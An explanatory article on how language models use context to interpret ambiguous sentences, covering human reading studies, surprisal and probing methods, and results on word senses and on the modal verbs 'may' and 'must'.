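# How language models use context to interpret ambiguous sentences

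## Ambiguous sentences, context and language models

"The hunter killed the poacher with a rifle" can mean that the hunter used a rifle or that the poacher was carrying one. After "There was a hunter and a poacher", people mostly think the hunter used the rifle. After "There was a hunter and two poachers", "with a rifle" may identify which poacher died, so people more often think the poacher was carrying it. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly longer version of this pair to test whether two chatbots respond to the extra poacher as people do.

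A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict words, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A reading is a meaning a sentence can have, and a sentence with two or more readings is ambiguous. Disambiguating context is whatever makes one reading the intended one. Without disambiguating context, both people and models tend to choose a preferred reading, called the default reading. The context effect is how much the choice of reading shifts when the same sentence appears in a different context.

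### What counts as ambiguity

Linguists and philosophers use "ambiguous" more narrowly than everyday speakers, who apply it to almost any unclear remark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), an ambiguous expression has several legitimate interpretations within one language. "Bat", for example, can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Bald" is vague rather than ambiguous, because its single meaning has no sharp boundary and some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* also treats the two as distinct kinds of uncertainty, and locates vagueness in the meanings of particular terms.

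A sentence can leave out information without being ambiguous. "I am going to visit my aunt" doesn't specify whether she is a mother's sister or a father's sister, but "aunt" has a single meaning that covers both. The encyclopedia's best example is "I ordered filet mignon". A diner who gets the steak raw will protest that this wasn't the order, while a butcher's customer expects it raw. The sentence has the same meaning in both places, and the setting supplies the missing detail. So context contributes a lot to interpretation even when there are no competing readings, and a test of disambiguation has to separate such cases from real ambiguity.

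Five kinds of ambiguity have received most of the attention:

- A word with two senses. "We found a bat in the attic."
- A pronoun with two candidates. "Anna phoned Maria when she got home" doesn't settle who got home.
- "Every" together with "a". "Every woman squeezed a man" allows a different man for each woman, or one much-squeezed man. Linguists describe this as a difference in scope, meaning which of the two words governs the other.
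- A phrase that can attach in two places. In "Johnny attacked the cat with the rubber mouse", the mouse is either Johnny's weapon or the cat's toy.
- A garden path, a sentence whose opening leads readers to a reading that its ending rules out. "The tycoon sold the oil tracts wanted revenge" is grammatical, but only if somebody sold the tracts to the tycoon. Most people take the tycoon for the seller and come to grief at "wanted".

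Pronouns fit the strict definition least well. "I" has one meaning and refers to whoever is speaking, and one could say much the same of "she". The encyclopedia reports a heated debate about whether the problem with pronouns is one of grammar, meaning or use. In practice, a reader or a program still has to choose between two candidates, as with "bat".

The tycoon sentence is locally ambiguous, meaning that only one reading is still possible by the end. The hunter sentence is globally ambiguous, since a reader can finish it and still not know whose rifle it was. The same construction can produce either kind of ambiguity. "Johnny attacked the cat with the rubber mouse" stays ambiguous, whereas the last word of "Johnny attacked the cat with the short hair" settles the meaning, because nobody uses short hair as a weapon. The sentence itself resolves a local ambiguity, so the only issue is how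 easily a reader reaches the correct reading. A global ambiguity can be resolved only by information from outside the sentence, if it can be resolved at all.

### Where the help comes from

Some of the context that resolves an ambiguity is in the sentence itself. In "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm", which Cai and colleagues also used, "accepted" and "accountancy firm" indicate that "post" means a job rather than mail. The verb can also affect whether a later phrase attaches to the verb or to the noun. Snedeker and Yuan (2008) contrast "Allison hit the cake with the…" with "Allison liked the cake with the…". "Hit" suggests that an instrument will follow, while "liked" doesn't. They add that intonation helps, since a pause before "with" favours attachment to the verb and a pause before "the cake" favours attachment to the cake. Writing mostly omits these pauses, so a model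 trained on text lacks a cue that listeners have.

Earlier sentences can also help by setting a topic or by establishing how many things a phrase might refer to, as in the example with one or two poachers. The second kind of help is called referential context.

Readers also use world knowledge to interpret ambiguous sentences. According to the encyclopedia, "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" can mean that the same person has an accident every 10 seconds. Nothing in the sentence or before it rules out this reading, but readers don't consider it because they know how accidents work. A fact about the world that makes one reading more likely is a plausibility cue.

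A listener may use more than one source of context at once. "Bonnet" usually means part of a car to a British listener and a hat to an American. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which British participants thought of the American senses of such words more often when they heard them in an American accent. To do this, they needed both a cue about the speaker and knowledge of the two dialects. The distinction between sources still matters for a language model, because surrounding words and earlier sentences are in the input, while knowledge about car accidents or dialects must come from training.

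### How people do it

The standard human result on referential context comes from *Interaction with context during human sentence processing* (Altmann and Steedman, 1988). In an early account of the work, *The Resolution of Local Syntactic Ambiguity by the Human Sentence Processing Mechanism*, Altmann gives materials in which a burglar carrying dynamite breaks into a house and finds either two safes or a safe and a jewelry box. One container holds diamonds and the other emeralds. Participants then read either "The burglar blew open the safe with the dynamite" or "The burglar blew open the safe with the diamonds". The last word determines whether the "with" phrase describes the action or the safe, and reading time is used to measure how prepared people were for that interpretation.

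According to the leading theory of the day, readers start with the simplest grammatical structure, here attaching "with…" to the verb, and consult the context only if that fails. The theory therefore predicts that "with the diamonds" is slow to read in every context. Altmann found instead that reading times for the diamonds sentence differed by 230 milliseconds between the two contexts, and that after two safes people read it 348 milliseconds faster than the dynamite sentence. The number of safes barely affected the dynamite sentence (a 78-millisecond difference, which Altmann counted as no effect). Altmann's explanation was that a phrase describing how somebody did something presupposes that the reader already knows it was done. In a second experiment, readers learned beforehand that the safe had been blown open, and context affected both sentences, by 113 milliseconds for the diamonds and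 358 for the dynamite.

A second safe matters because people add a description when they need one to pick something out. As Ferreira et al. (2013) put it, nobody says "the big car" when there is only one car in question. "The safe" presupposes that the reader can tell which safe is meant. When there is only one, the reader can tell without further description, so "with…" is free to describe the action. But when there are two, the reader needs the "with…" phrase to identify the right one. The account also explains the default reading of this construction. Without context, a reader will assume there is just one safe, and so will lean towards attaching "with…" to the verb.

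Spivey-Knowlton (1992), in *Another Context Effect in Sentence Processing*, thought this explanation too narrow. When a burglar plans to blow open a safe and then finds two, readers may be waiting to learn which one he picks. If so, they should tend to attach an ambiguous phrase to whatever the context leaves unresolved, including an action. To test this, Spivey-Knowlton gave 24 students stories with one person in question and two similar events, such as a boy on the subway who swings a whip at one passenger and pretends to hit another with a bat. In one set of sentences, the second event made readers more likely to attach "with…" to the verb. In another set, designed so that the verbs and nouns favoured attachment to the noun, context had no effect. The null result seems as important as the positive one, since it suggests that context has limited power to override cues inside the sentence.

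People also make mistakes. In the same experiment, they answered 9.4% of comprehension questions wrongly after sentences that attached the phrase to the noun, against 1.6% after sentences that attached it to the verb, even though the final noun always made the correct attachment clear. *On not being led down the kindergarten path* is more optimistic, arguing that adults are led down garden paths almost exclusively when the context is missing or unsuitable. Psychologists have long argued about whether context guides the first interpretation or only its later repair. That dispute matters less for judging a model's final interpretation, because on either view people end up using the context.

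The burglar result is only a rough benchmark for the hunter sentence. In Altmann's context, each safe has different contents, so "with the diamonds" identifies one the reader already knows about. The poacher context mentions two poachers but doesn't say that either is armed. "Rifle" also fits the hunter and the poacher equally well, and Cai and colleagues collected yes-or-no answers instead of reading times, with no human averages from this experiment for comparison. The human work supports expecting more attachment to the poacher when there are two, but it gives no figure that a model should match.

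### How a language model processes a sentence

A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. At this stage, "bat" has the same list whether the sentence is about an attic or a cricket field.

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them, and each layer computes a new list for every token out of the lists below. Researchers call these lists hidden states. The step that brings in context is attention. For each token *i* the layer computes a "query" *q* and for each available token *j* a "key" *k*, both of them lists of numbers of length *d*, and turns their match into a weight:

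weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

The sum runs over all the tokens available to *i*, so the weights add up to one. The layer then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to token *i*'s hidden state. In "The umpire picked up the bat", a high weight on "umpire" can move the hidden state of "bat" towards the meaning of a wooden bat. After this, the layer transforms each token's hidden state separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the results.

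The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A chatbot picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, over hundreds of billions of tokens, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model never has to record that the rifle was the hunter's, so researchers infer its reading from indirect signs such as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word.

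GPT models are causal, meaning that each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. In "The bat flew off", a causal model computes the hidden state of "bat" without any information from "flew" and does not revise it later. If "flew" settles the sense, any correction has to appear in the states of "flew" and later words. Masked models, the best known of which is Google's BERT, learn to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides, so "flew" can directly affect how they represent "bat". It is therefore fair to expect different things of the two kinds of model, especially on garden-path sentences, where the decisive word comes late.

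The amount of training matters too. A base model, or pre-trained model, has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and good answers, typically with people's ratings of its replies. The two chatbots in the hunter experiment, ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna, are instruction-tuned. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) warns that people use "large language model" both for the bare predictor and for the whole system around it. A chatbot's wrong answer may come from the extra training, the wording of the request or the underlying predictor, and one wrong answer isn't enough to identify which.

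### What word prediction could teach

There is a good argument that predicting words should teach disambiguation, because the next word often depends on the reading. After "We found a bat in the attic", words like "hanging" or "asleep" are likely if the bat is an animal and far less likely if it is a piece of sports equipment. If a story introduces two poachers and the one with the rifle is killed, "the other" becomes a likely continuation, and a model that has kept track of how many poachers there are will predict it better. Training favors any internal arrangement that improves such predictions, and it doesn't require sentences labeled with their readings.

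Resolving an ambiguity improves a model's predictions only when the reading changes the next words, and often it doesn't. If a story leaves unclear who had a rifle and never mentions the rifle again, a model loses nothing by ignoring the question. A model can also do well by defaulting to the more common reading, since always attaching a phrase to the verb is simple and usually right where most phrases of that kind attach to the verb. Or it can spread probability over continuations that suit both readings, which is sensible for prediction but doesn't help someone who wants to know who had the rifle.

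*Talking About Large Language Models* stresses that people learn language in a world they share with other speakers, while a model has a statistical record of what they wrote. Writers rarely state what every reader knows, so some cues about which readings are plausible may seldom appear in that record, though a very large record still contains a great deal of world knowledge. Neither argument settles much in advance, and early results were mixed. In tests of ChatGPT from January 2023, Cai and colleagues found that an earlier sentence about a job shifted the sense the model gave to "post", but mentioning a second poacher did not change its choice of attachment.

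## How researchers tell which reading a model has chosen

Besides measuring surprisal, researchers can infer a model's reading from the text it generates or from its hidden states, or ask the model directly if it is a chatbot. These methods don't always agree, so whether a model appears to follow or ignore a context depends partly on the method used.

### Comparing probabilities

Surprisal is most useful when one word in the sentence decides between the readings. Its formula is

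surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ P(*w* | the words before *w*)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. A word with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with probability 0.01 has 6.64. Suppose a model gives "remained" a probability of 0.25 in "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm" and 0.01 in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". The shorter sentence is a garden path, in which the girl at first seems to be feeding the lamb. The difference of 4.64 bits, a factor of 25 in probability, suggests that the model also favored that reading at first. The word must be the same in both sentences because a rare word has high surprisal almost anywhere.

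Real gaps can be about this large. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites a difference of about 4 bits for sentences of this type in GPT-2, a causal model OpenAI released in 2019. Such a gap is evidence about what the model expected before the deciding word, but it doesn't show whether the model reaches the right reading afterwards.

The hunter sentence has no deciding word, so a researcher has to supply one. One way is to append "The rifle belonged to the" and compare two continuations:

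log-odds = log₂ P("hunter" | text) − log₂ P("poacher" | text)

A positive value favours the hunter, and zero means the two are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.25 and 0.01 would give log-odds of +4.64.

A continuation can also be more probable for reasons unrelated to the reading. A story about two poachers may make the word "poacher" more likely regardless of who had the rifle. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, points out that a model divides its probability among different spellings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so the best-supported answer can score lower than one with a single spelling. Each extra word also lowers a continuation's total probability. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a test of Romanian grammar, describes one correction, which subtracts the log-probabilities of the individual words from the total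 and then divides by length.

### Sampling completions

A researcher can let the model write the continuations instead of choosing them in advance. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, introduced this method to measure uncertainty about sentence structure. They took the openings of sentences from earlier experiments on people and had two models continue each opening 100 times, drawing each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. They then used a parser, a program that labels grammatical roles, to sort the completions by which reading they fit. Linguists checked 80 GPT-2 completions for each type of ambiguity and agreed with the automatic labels on 91% to 99% of them.

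The models were the smallest GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running memory from word to word. The three types of ambiguity gave different results:

| Opening | Two ways to continue | Share of the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| The employees understood the contract… | "well" or "would be changed" | 27% in GPT-2, 19% in the LSTM |
| Even though the band left the party… | "I stayed" or "went on for another hour" | 3% in GPT-2, 4% in the LSTM |
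| Mary thinks that the pants suit… | "is pretty" or "me well" | about 40% in both |

Both models often kept two readings open for the contract and the suit, but almost never for the party. Given the same opening, a model computes the same hidden states every time, and randomness enters only when it samples words. A mixture of completions therefore means that those states leave both readings possible, though not necessarily that the model has built two separate grammatical analyses.

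Cues usually had the expected effect. Adding "that" before "the contract", or a comma after "left", moved nearly all completions to the second reading. The models were less reliable with "these pants suit", where "these" should make "suit" a verb. Some of GPT-2's completions also mixed two structures, as in "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned", an error that a surprisal score at "began" wouldn't have revealed. This happened in about a quarter of its completions when the opening contained the deciding word but no comma.

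For the contract sentences, Aina and Linzen also compared the two methods. The surprisal gap at the deciding word tended to be larger when the second reading made up a smaller share of the samples, with rank correlations of −0.70 for GPT-2 and −0.81 for the LSTM. When they restricted GPT-2 to its most likely words, the share of the second reading fell from 27% to 22%, so the same model can look more or less decided depending on the sampling settings.

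Both models are tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the method. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) applies it to 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The method works best on unfinished sentences. After a complete sentence like the hunter's, a model may write a hundred continuations that never mention the rifle again, and these don't show which reading it chose.

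### Comparing hidden states

If context changes the sense of a word, the change should show up in the word's hidden state. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested this with "may" and "must". "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation, or a conclusion that somebody draws from Alex's empty bedroom. For each sense, they collected labeled sentences, added up the hidden states of "must" in the model's last four layers, and averaged the results into a sense prototype. They then took a sentence that had not gone into the average, computed the same sum and measured its closeness to each prototype with cosine similarity:

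cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* is the state of the new "must" and *v* is a prototype. The value is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes. Researchers take the sense whose prototype gives the higher value as the model's reading.

In a causal model, this method misses any evidence that comes after "must". On sentences without earlier context, the method recognised 87% of the conclusion uses of "must" in RoBERTa, a masked model, and 8% in GPT-2, a causal model. Başar and colleagues attribute the difference to RoBERTa's access to the words after "must". A causal model may therefore score low only because the researcher measured its reading too early in the sentence.

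### Asking the model

The most direct method is to ask the model a comprehension question such as "Did the poacher have the rifle?" Cai and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Vicuna questions of this kind. Researchers can also use a forced choice, giving the model two paraphrases, "The hunter used a rifle" and "The poacher had a rifle", and asking which one the sentence means. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, uses forced choice for chat models such as GPT-5 because researchers can't see their probabilities directly.

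Asking a model which reading it chose also tests whether it can understand the question and report its interpretation in the required form. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' answers to questions about words and sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to the same words and sentences. In six models of the time, the probabilities generally gave equal or better results. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

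Later results give more support to asking models directly. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of the sentences, while larger ones did better when asked. Most models scored well on both measures, but the two agreed only weakly on individual items (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The study tested grammar rather than meaning, but it is still a good reason not to treat probability scores and answers as interchangeable. A wrong answer from a small model is weak evidence that it misread the sentence. For a large chatbot, the answer is probably the better measure, and it is also what users get.

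### Accuracy and the context effect

Whichever measure a researcher uses, the share of correct readings can be misleading. The context effect compares the same sentence in two contexts:

context effect = P(reading A | context favouring A) − P(reading A | context favouring B)

The score is 1 if the model always follows the context and 0 if the context makes no difference. A negative value means the context shifts the model toward the wrong reading.

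In an invented test, 100 short stories all end with the hunter sentence. The context makes the rifle the hunter's in 80 stories and the poacher's in 20. One model answers "the hunter" in 76 of the 80 and in 18 of the 20. It is right 78 times, but its context effect is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, because it gives its default reading almost regardless of the story and that reading is right in most of them. A second model answers "the hunter" in 64 of the 80 and in 2 of the 20. It is right 82 times, only four more than the first, but its context effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

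Başar and colleagues found a real case close to the first model. They tested GPT-2 on 1,009 sentences with "may" and no earlier context, of which 875 expressed possibility and the rest permission. The prototype method gave the right sense 89% of the time, recognising 99% of the possibility uses but only 26% of the permission uses. In a second set, the same sentence followed contexts written to favour each sense and checked by 25 people. There the method recognised 95% of the possibility uses and 97% of the permission uses, a context effect of 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. So GPT-2 was using possibility as its default for "may" when it had little else to go on, and dropped it when the context was clear.

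Both shares are worth reporting along with their difference. If the share of reading A falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the context effect is a fairly large 0.35, but the model still chooses A most of the time in a context that favours B.

### What can go wrong

Some models prefer "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether one statement followed from another, for example whether somebody who is "probably" coming "might" come. They computed accuracy separately for questions where "yes" was right and where "no" was right, and took the lower of the two as the model's score. Only 9 models scored above 50%. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, was right 55% of the time overall because it almost always answered "yes", but it was right on only 9.5% of the questions where the answer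 was "no". Others, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, leaned towards "no". The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the figures describe quick answers.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that changing only the question format shifted models' answers substantially. On English legal texts, GPT-4o chose the second of two options 37% of the time, but when asked whether the first option was correct, it said "no" 63% of the time. When the question was "Do you disagree…?", so that "no" meant the first option, all five models said "no" less often than they had originally chosen that option. They seem to have leaned away from the option that the question named, which doesn't quite fit Braun's interpretation that models lean towards "no" whatever it means. For the hunter sentence, the remedy is to ask both whether the hunter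 had the rifle and whether the poacher did. A steady bias also largely cancels out of the context effect, because it raises or lowers both of the shares being compared.

The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer of multiple-choice questions through all four positions. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied by as much as 56.9 points. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, and by up to 20.8 points in Chinese. Reasoning before answering reduced the variation for most models. Song and colleagues controlled for order by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

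Wording can produce even larger differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when Hasan and colleagues asked "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", but 18% of the time when they used "not correct" and "not valid" instead. This may be partly because "Is it not correct that…?" is ambiguous, since people often use it to invite agreement.

A fair comparison with people also requires comparable instructions. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) re-examined a finding that models did worse than people on sentences with nested clauses. The people had received 40 training trials with feedback, while the models had received no instructions or examples. After seeing two example sentences, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, made fewer errors than the people in every condition.

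Lampinen also searched Chinchilla's training data and found none of the test sentences, a check that is impossible when a company keeps its data private. Contamination is a particular risk in ambiguity research because linguists reuse famous sentences and publish them with explanations, so a model may have seen both the sentence and its analysis. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that searches for exact matches miss paraphrased test items, which still raise scores. Writing new items is safer. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) uses newly written comprehension questions about a well-known set of stories, in case the model had memorised the published ones.

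Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a property in a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In an experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to choose an item from about fifty candidates. When it chose the wrong one, a probe trained on its hidden states in such cases still recovered the right one 74% of the time. The probe may also have learned something that is only correlated with the property. Word frequency, for instance, is correlated with part of speech, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

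Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can detect in a model and what the model uses. They split the hidden state of Google's Gemma 2 9B into thousands of features as it judged statements true or false. They then compared the 16 features that mattered most to a probe with the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive, and only two were on both lists. Using longer lists, they found 16 shared features to remove, which changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%.

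Sense prototypes have the same weakness. The hidden state for "may" can lie close to the permission prototype even if no later layer uses the difference. To test whether later layers use it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes, for example by activation patching, which swaps in hidden states from another input.

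## Words and phrases with several senses

### From one vector per word to one per use

For most of the 2010s, language software gave each word a single list of numbers, or vector, that was the same in every sentence. The best-known method, Word2vec (2013), learned the vectors from the words that tend to appear nearby, so the vector for "star" reflected both astronomy and film. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work reporting that such a vector could capture several senses of a word, but only if all of them were frequent and about equally common. Some researchers gave each sense its own vector, but a program still had to work out which sense was meant before it could look up the vector.

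BERT and similar models compute a word's hidden state from the sentence around it, so the same word can have different hidden states in different sentences. Loureiro and colleagues tested how well BERT's hidden states separate senses, using twenty ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "Java", whose senses people can easily tell apart. They compared fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on sentences labelled with the right sense, with a prototype method, which averages the hidden states for each sense and leaves the model unchanged. The prototype method worked well with three examples per sense, and further examples added little.

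Averaging was also less biased than fine-tuning towards a word's most common sense. This is probably because fine-tuning rewards a model for every correct answer, which favors the most common sense when most examples use it, whereas averaging produces one prototype per sense however many examples there are. *How Much Do Pretrained Language Models Know About Word Senses?*, by Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli, applies averaging to several masked models. The best of these separated senses about 15 percentage points more accurately in its middle layers than in its last layer.

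### Choosing from a dictionary's list

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing a word's sense in a given sentence from a fixed list. For English, the list usually comes from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 models on 4,861 words in context. GPT-5.5 chose the right sense in 95.6% of cases, Claude Fable 5 in 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 94.9%, scores too close to rank. Phi-4 Mini, a small open model, scored 64.0%. Always choosing WordNet's first sense, which is the most frequent one, gives 61.6%.

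A preference for common senses can't explain the top scores. The most common sense, which is listed first, is wrong for 38.4% of the words, but GPT-5.5 got only 4.4% wrong. Even if all its mistakes were on words used in a less common sense, it got (38.4 − 4.4) / 38.4 ≈ 89% of those words right. The order of the list also had little effect. When Philippov and colleagues shuffled the senses for five models, accuracy fell by 0.23 points on average.

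Most of the useful context was in the sentence itself. Adding the five sentences before it and the one after raised the accuracy of two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B, by 0.91 and 0.78 points. The neighbouring text is sometimes needed. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", "the study" could mean the research or the paper describing it, and only a mention of "the report" in the next sentence shows that it means the paper. But such cases are rare enough that a high score on this test is weak evidence that a model uses earlier sentences well.

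Older systems, which learned from hand-labelled text, leaned towards the dominant sense, partly because of faults in the labels. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, the standard training collection, and the share of words labelled with their first sense fell from 73.7% to 68.1%. When they retrained three older systems on the new labels, accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on words used in a less common sense and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the others.

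The same researchers also corrected the test. They sent three professional lexicographers 363 items on which most versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the existing answer, and changed 211 answers as a result. Because of this selection, a change could only move an answer towards a sense that some model preferred, so the corrections need to be interpreted with care. However, the lexicographers worked independently and didn't know which sense any model had chosen, and Claude Fable 5, released after the selection, gained almost as much from the corrections as GPT-5.5 did (3.3 points against 3.8). Even on the earlier answers, GPT-5.5 scored 91.8%, a large improvement on GPT-4o, which scored 82.5 on 400 items in a 2025 study that Philippov and colleagues cite. A human expert scored 91.25 in that study.

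Many of the remaining mistakes concern distinctions that people don't reliably make either. WordNet, for example, has two astronomical senses of "star", which differ in whether the star is visible from Earth at night. On the 363 difficult items, all three lexicographers chose the same sense only 35.5% of the time. When Philippov and colleagues merged nearly identical senses, the lexicographers' agreement rose to 63.1%, and the best models scored 98.7% on the whole test.

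A model that isn't given a list of senses also has to decide how different two uses must be to count as different senses. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models two sentences containing the same word and asked whether the word meant the same in both. Llama 3 70B was right 85.9% of the time, and 95.3% when the prompt included the possible senses. It was right 97.0% of the time when asked to pick the sense of a word in a single sentence. Many of the models' errors came from splitting senses too finely. For example, one model treated "club" as having different senses when it referred to a sports club and to a decision-making body, while the human label counted both as organised groups. Such errors seem to come more from disagreement about what a sense is than from failure to use context.

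Some contexts make one sense of a word more likely without ruling out the others. A 2026 competition asked systems to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible a given sense was in a five-sentence story. In *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with people's, so it tracked degrees of plausibility fairly well, though imperfectly.

### "May" and "must"

The two senses of "may" and "must" often fit the same sentence, which makes these verbs a harder test of context than "bank". Başar and colleagues tested seven models on them. Three were the general-purpose models RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, a causal model more than fifty times the size of GPT-2. The other four were miniature versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two trained on about five million words of speech addressed to children and two on a similar amount of Wikipedia text.

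Başar and colleagues applied the prototype method to four datasets. The first contained isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, and the second contained 160 hand-written items that people had checked. The third came from recordings of mothers playing with two-year-olds, and the fourth added up to five earlier adult utterances to each sentence in the third. The researchers also measured the surprisal of "may" and "must", but only in the hand-written set, which had the matched pairs this measure requires.

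On isolated sentences, the causal models strongly favoured the more common meaning. In American English corpora, "may" expresses possibility 83% of the time and "must" expresses obligation 84% of the time. GPT-2 recognised 99% of the uses of "must" that state an obligation but only 8% of those that draw a conclusion. Pythia, a larger model, did little better, with 98% and 19%. Nobody has counted how often each sense appears in these models' training data, so the link to frequency is inferred from other texts.

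The recordings are the best evidence that earlier sentences help. The table gives the share of each use of "must" that the method recognised from the sentence alone and with the earlier utterances.

| Model | Obligation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80% → 69% | 26% → 75% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64% → 79% | 58% → 77% |
| RoBERTa | 86% → 89% | 86% → 96% |
| Small GPT-2, child-directed speech | 67% → 76% | 77% → 71% |
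| Small GPT-2, Wikipedia | 73% → 62% | 74% → 63% |
| Small RoBERTa, child-directed speech | 81% → 83% | 84% → 92% |
| Small RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 83% → 83% | 91% → 94% |

The earlier utterances made GPT-2 favour conclusions, which made it worse on obligations, but they also helped it tell the two senses apart. Without them, the method labelled 26% of the real conclusions and 20% of the obligations as conclusions, a gap of 6 points. With them, it labelled 75% and 31% as conclusions, a gap of 44 points. Pythia's gap grew from 22 points to 56. The small models gained less consistently, and the small GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia got worse at both senses.

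The gains are more convincing because nobody chose the earlier utterances to be helpful. Some were still very helpful, though. For example, an adult had said "I think they have run away" before the utterance "they must have run away".

The hand-written set gave higher scores, including GPT-2's context effect of 0.92 for "may", but its results are harder to interpret. In one pair of items, a sentence about Snow White living in the castle is followed by "the princess assures that the dwarfs may too", and a sentence about trolls turning to stone in sunlight is followed by "the wizard worries that the dwarfs may too". People assure others of permissions and worry about possibilities, so the verb before "the dwarfs may too" could be enough to separate the two senses without the earlier sentence.

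Başar and colleagues checked this by removing one cue at a time. Without the earlier sentence, GPT-2's context effect for "may" fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Without the main clause ("the wizard worries that"), it fell to 0.70. Pythia's fell from 0.90 to 0.83 and 0.60, respectively. Either cue alone therefore produces a fairly large effect, but the main clause matters more. Similarly, in the surprisal scores, the larger models still preferred the common meaning without the earlier sentence, but this preference mostly disappeared when the main clause was removed. Başar and colleagues attribute this to the third person whose view the clause reports. It could equally be due to the verb, since removing the clause removes both. They also did not check with people that the shortened items still had the intended readings.

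The prototype method might also separate "worries" from "assures" without measuring how the model interprets "may", because the hidden state of "may" includes information from earlier words. Running the same test on the word "dwarfs" would be a useful control. If its hidden state separated the two conditions equally well, the high score would be weak evidence about how the model interprets "may". The hand-written set therefore shows that larger models register differences in the surrounding words, most of them in the same sentence. The recordings are better evidence of whether models use earlier sentences, despite their lower scores.

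### When an earlier sense carries over

Reading a word in one sense makes people a little more likely to think of that sense when they next meet the word. Psychologists call this word-meaning priming. Cai and colleagues gave two chatbots 44 sentences, including "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm", and then asked them for a word associated with each word in a list of 39 ambiguous words. They counted an answer such as "work" for "post" as choosing the job sense.

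ChatGPT gave associates of the primed sense 53% of the time, compared with 33% when no sentence had used that sense. When the earlier sentence said "job" instead of "post", the figure was 38%, not reliably different from 33%. Vicuna's figures were lower (32%, 15% and 19%) but followed the same pattern. The topic of accountancy jobs therefore had little effect by itself, and most of the priming required the word "post" to have appeared in that sense.

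Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, repeated the experiment with 20 models as part of a benchmark that also tested 1,905 people. People chose the job sense of "post" 20% of the time after reading "post" in that sense and 18% after reading a synonym, while Llama-3.1-70B chose it 52% and 38% of the time. Duan and colleagues call the model's larger difference, 14 points compared with 2 for people, "over-priming". Of their ten experiments, this one produced the largest departure from human behaviour. Even after the synonym, the model chose the job sense about twice as often as people did, so repetition of the word explains only part of the gap.

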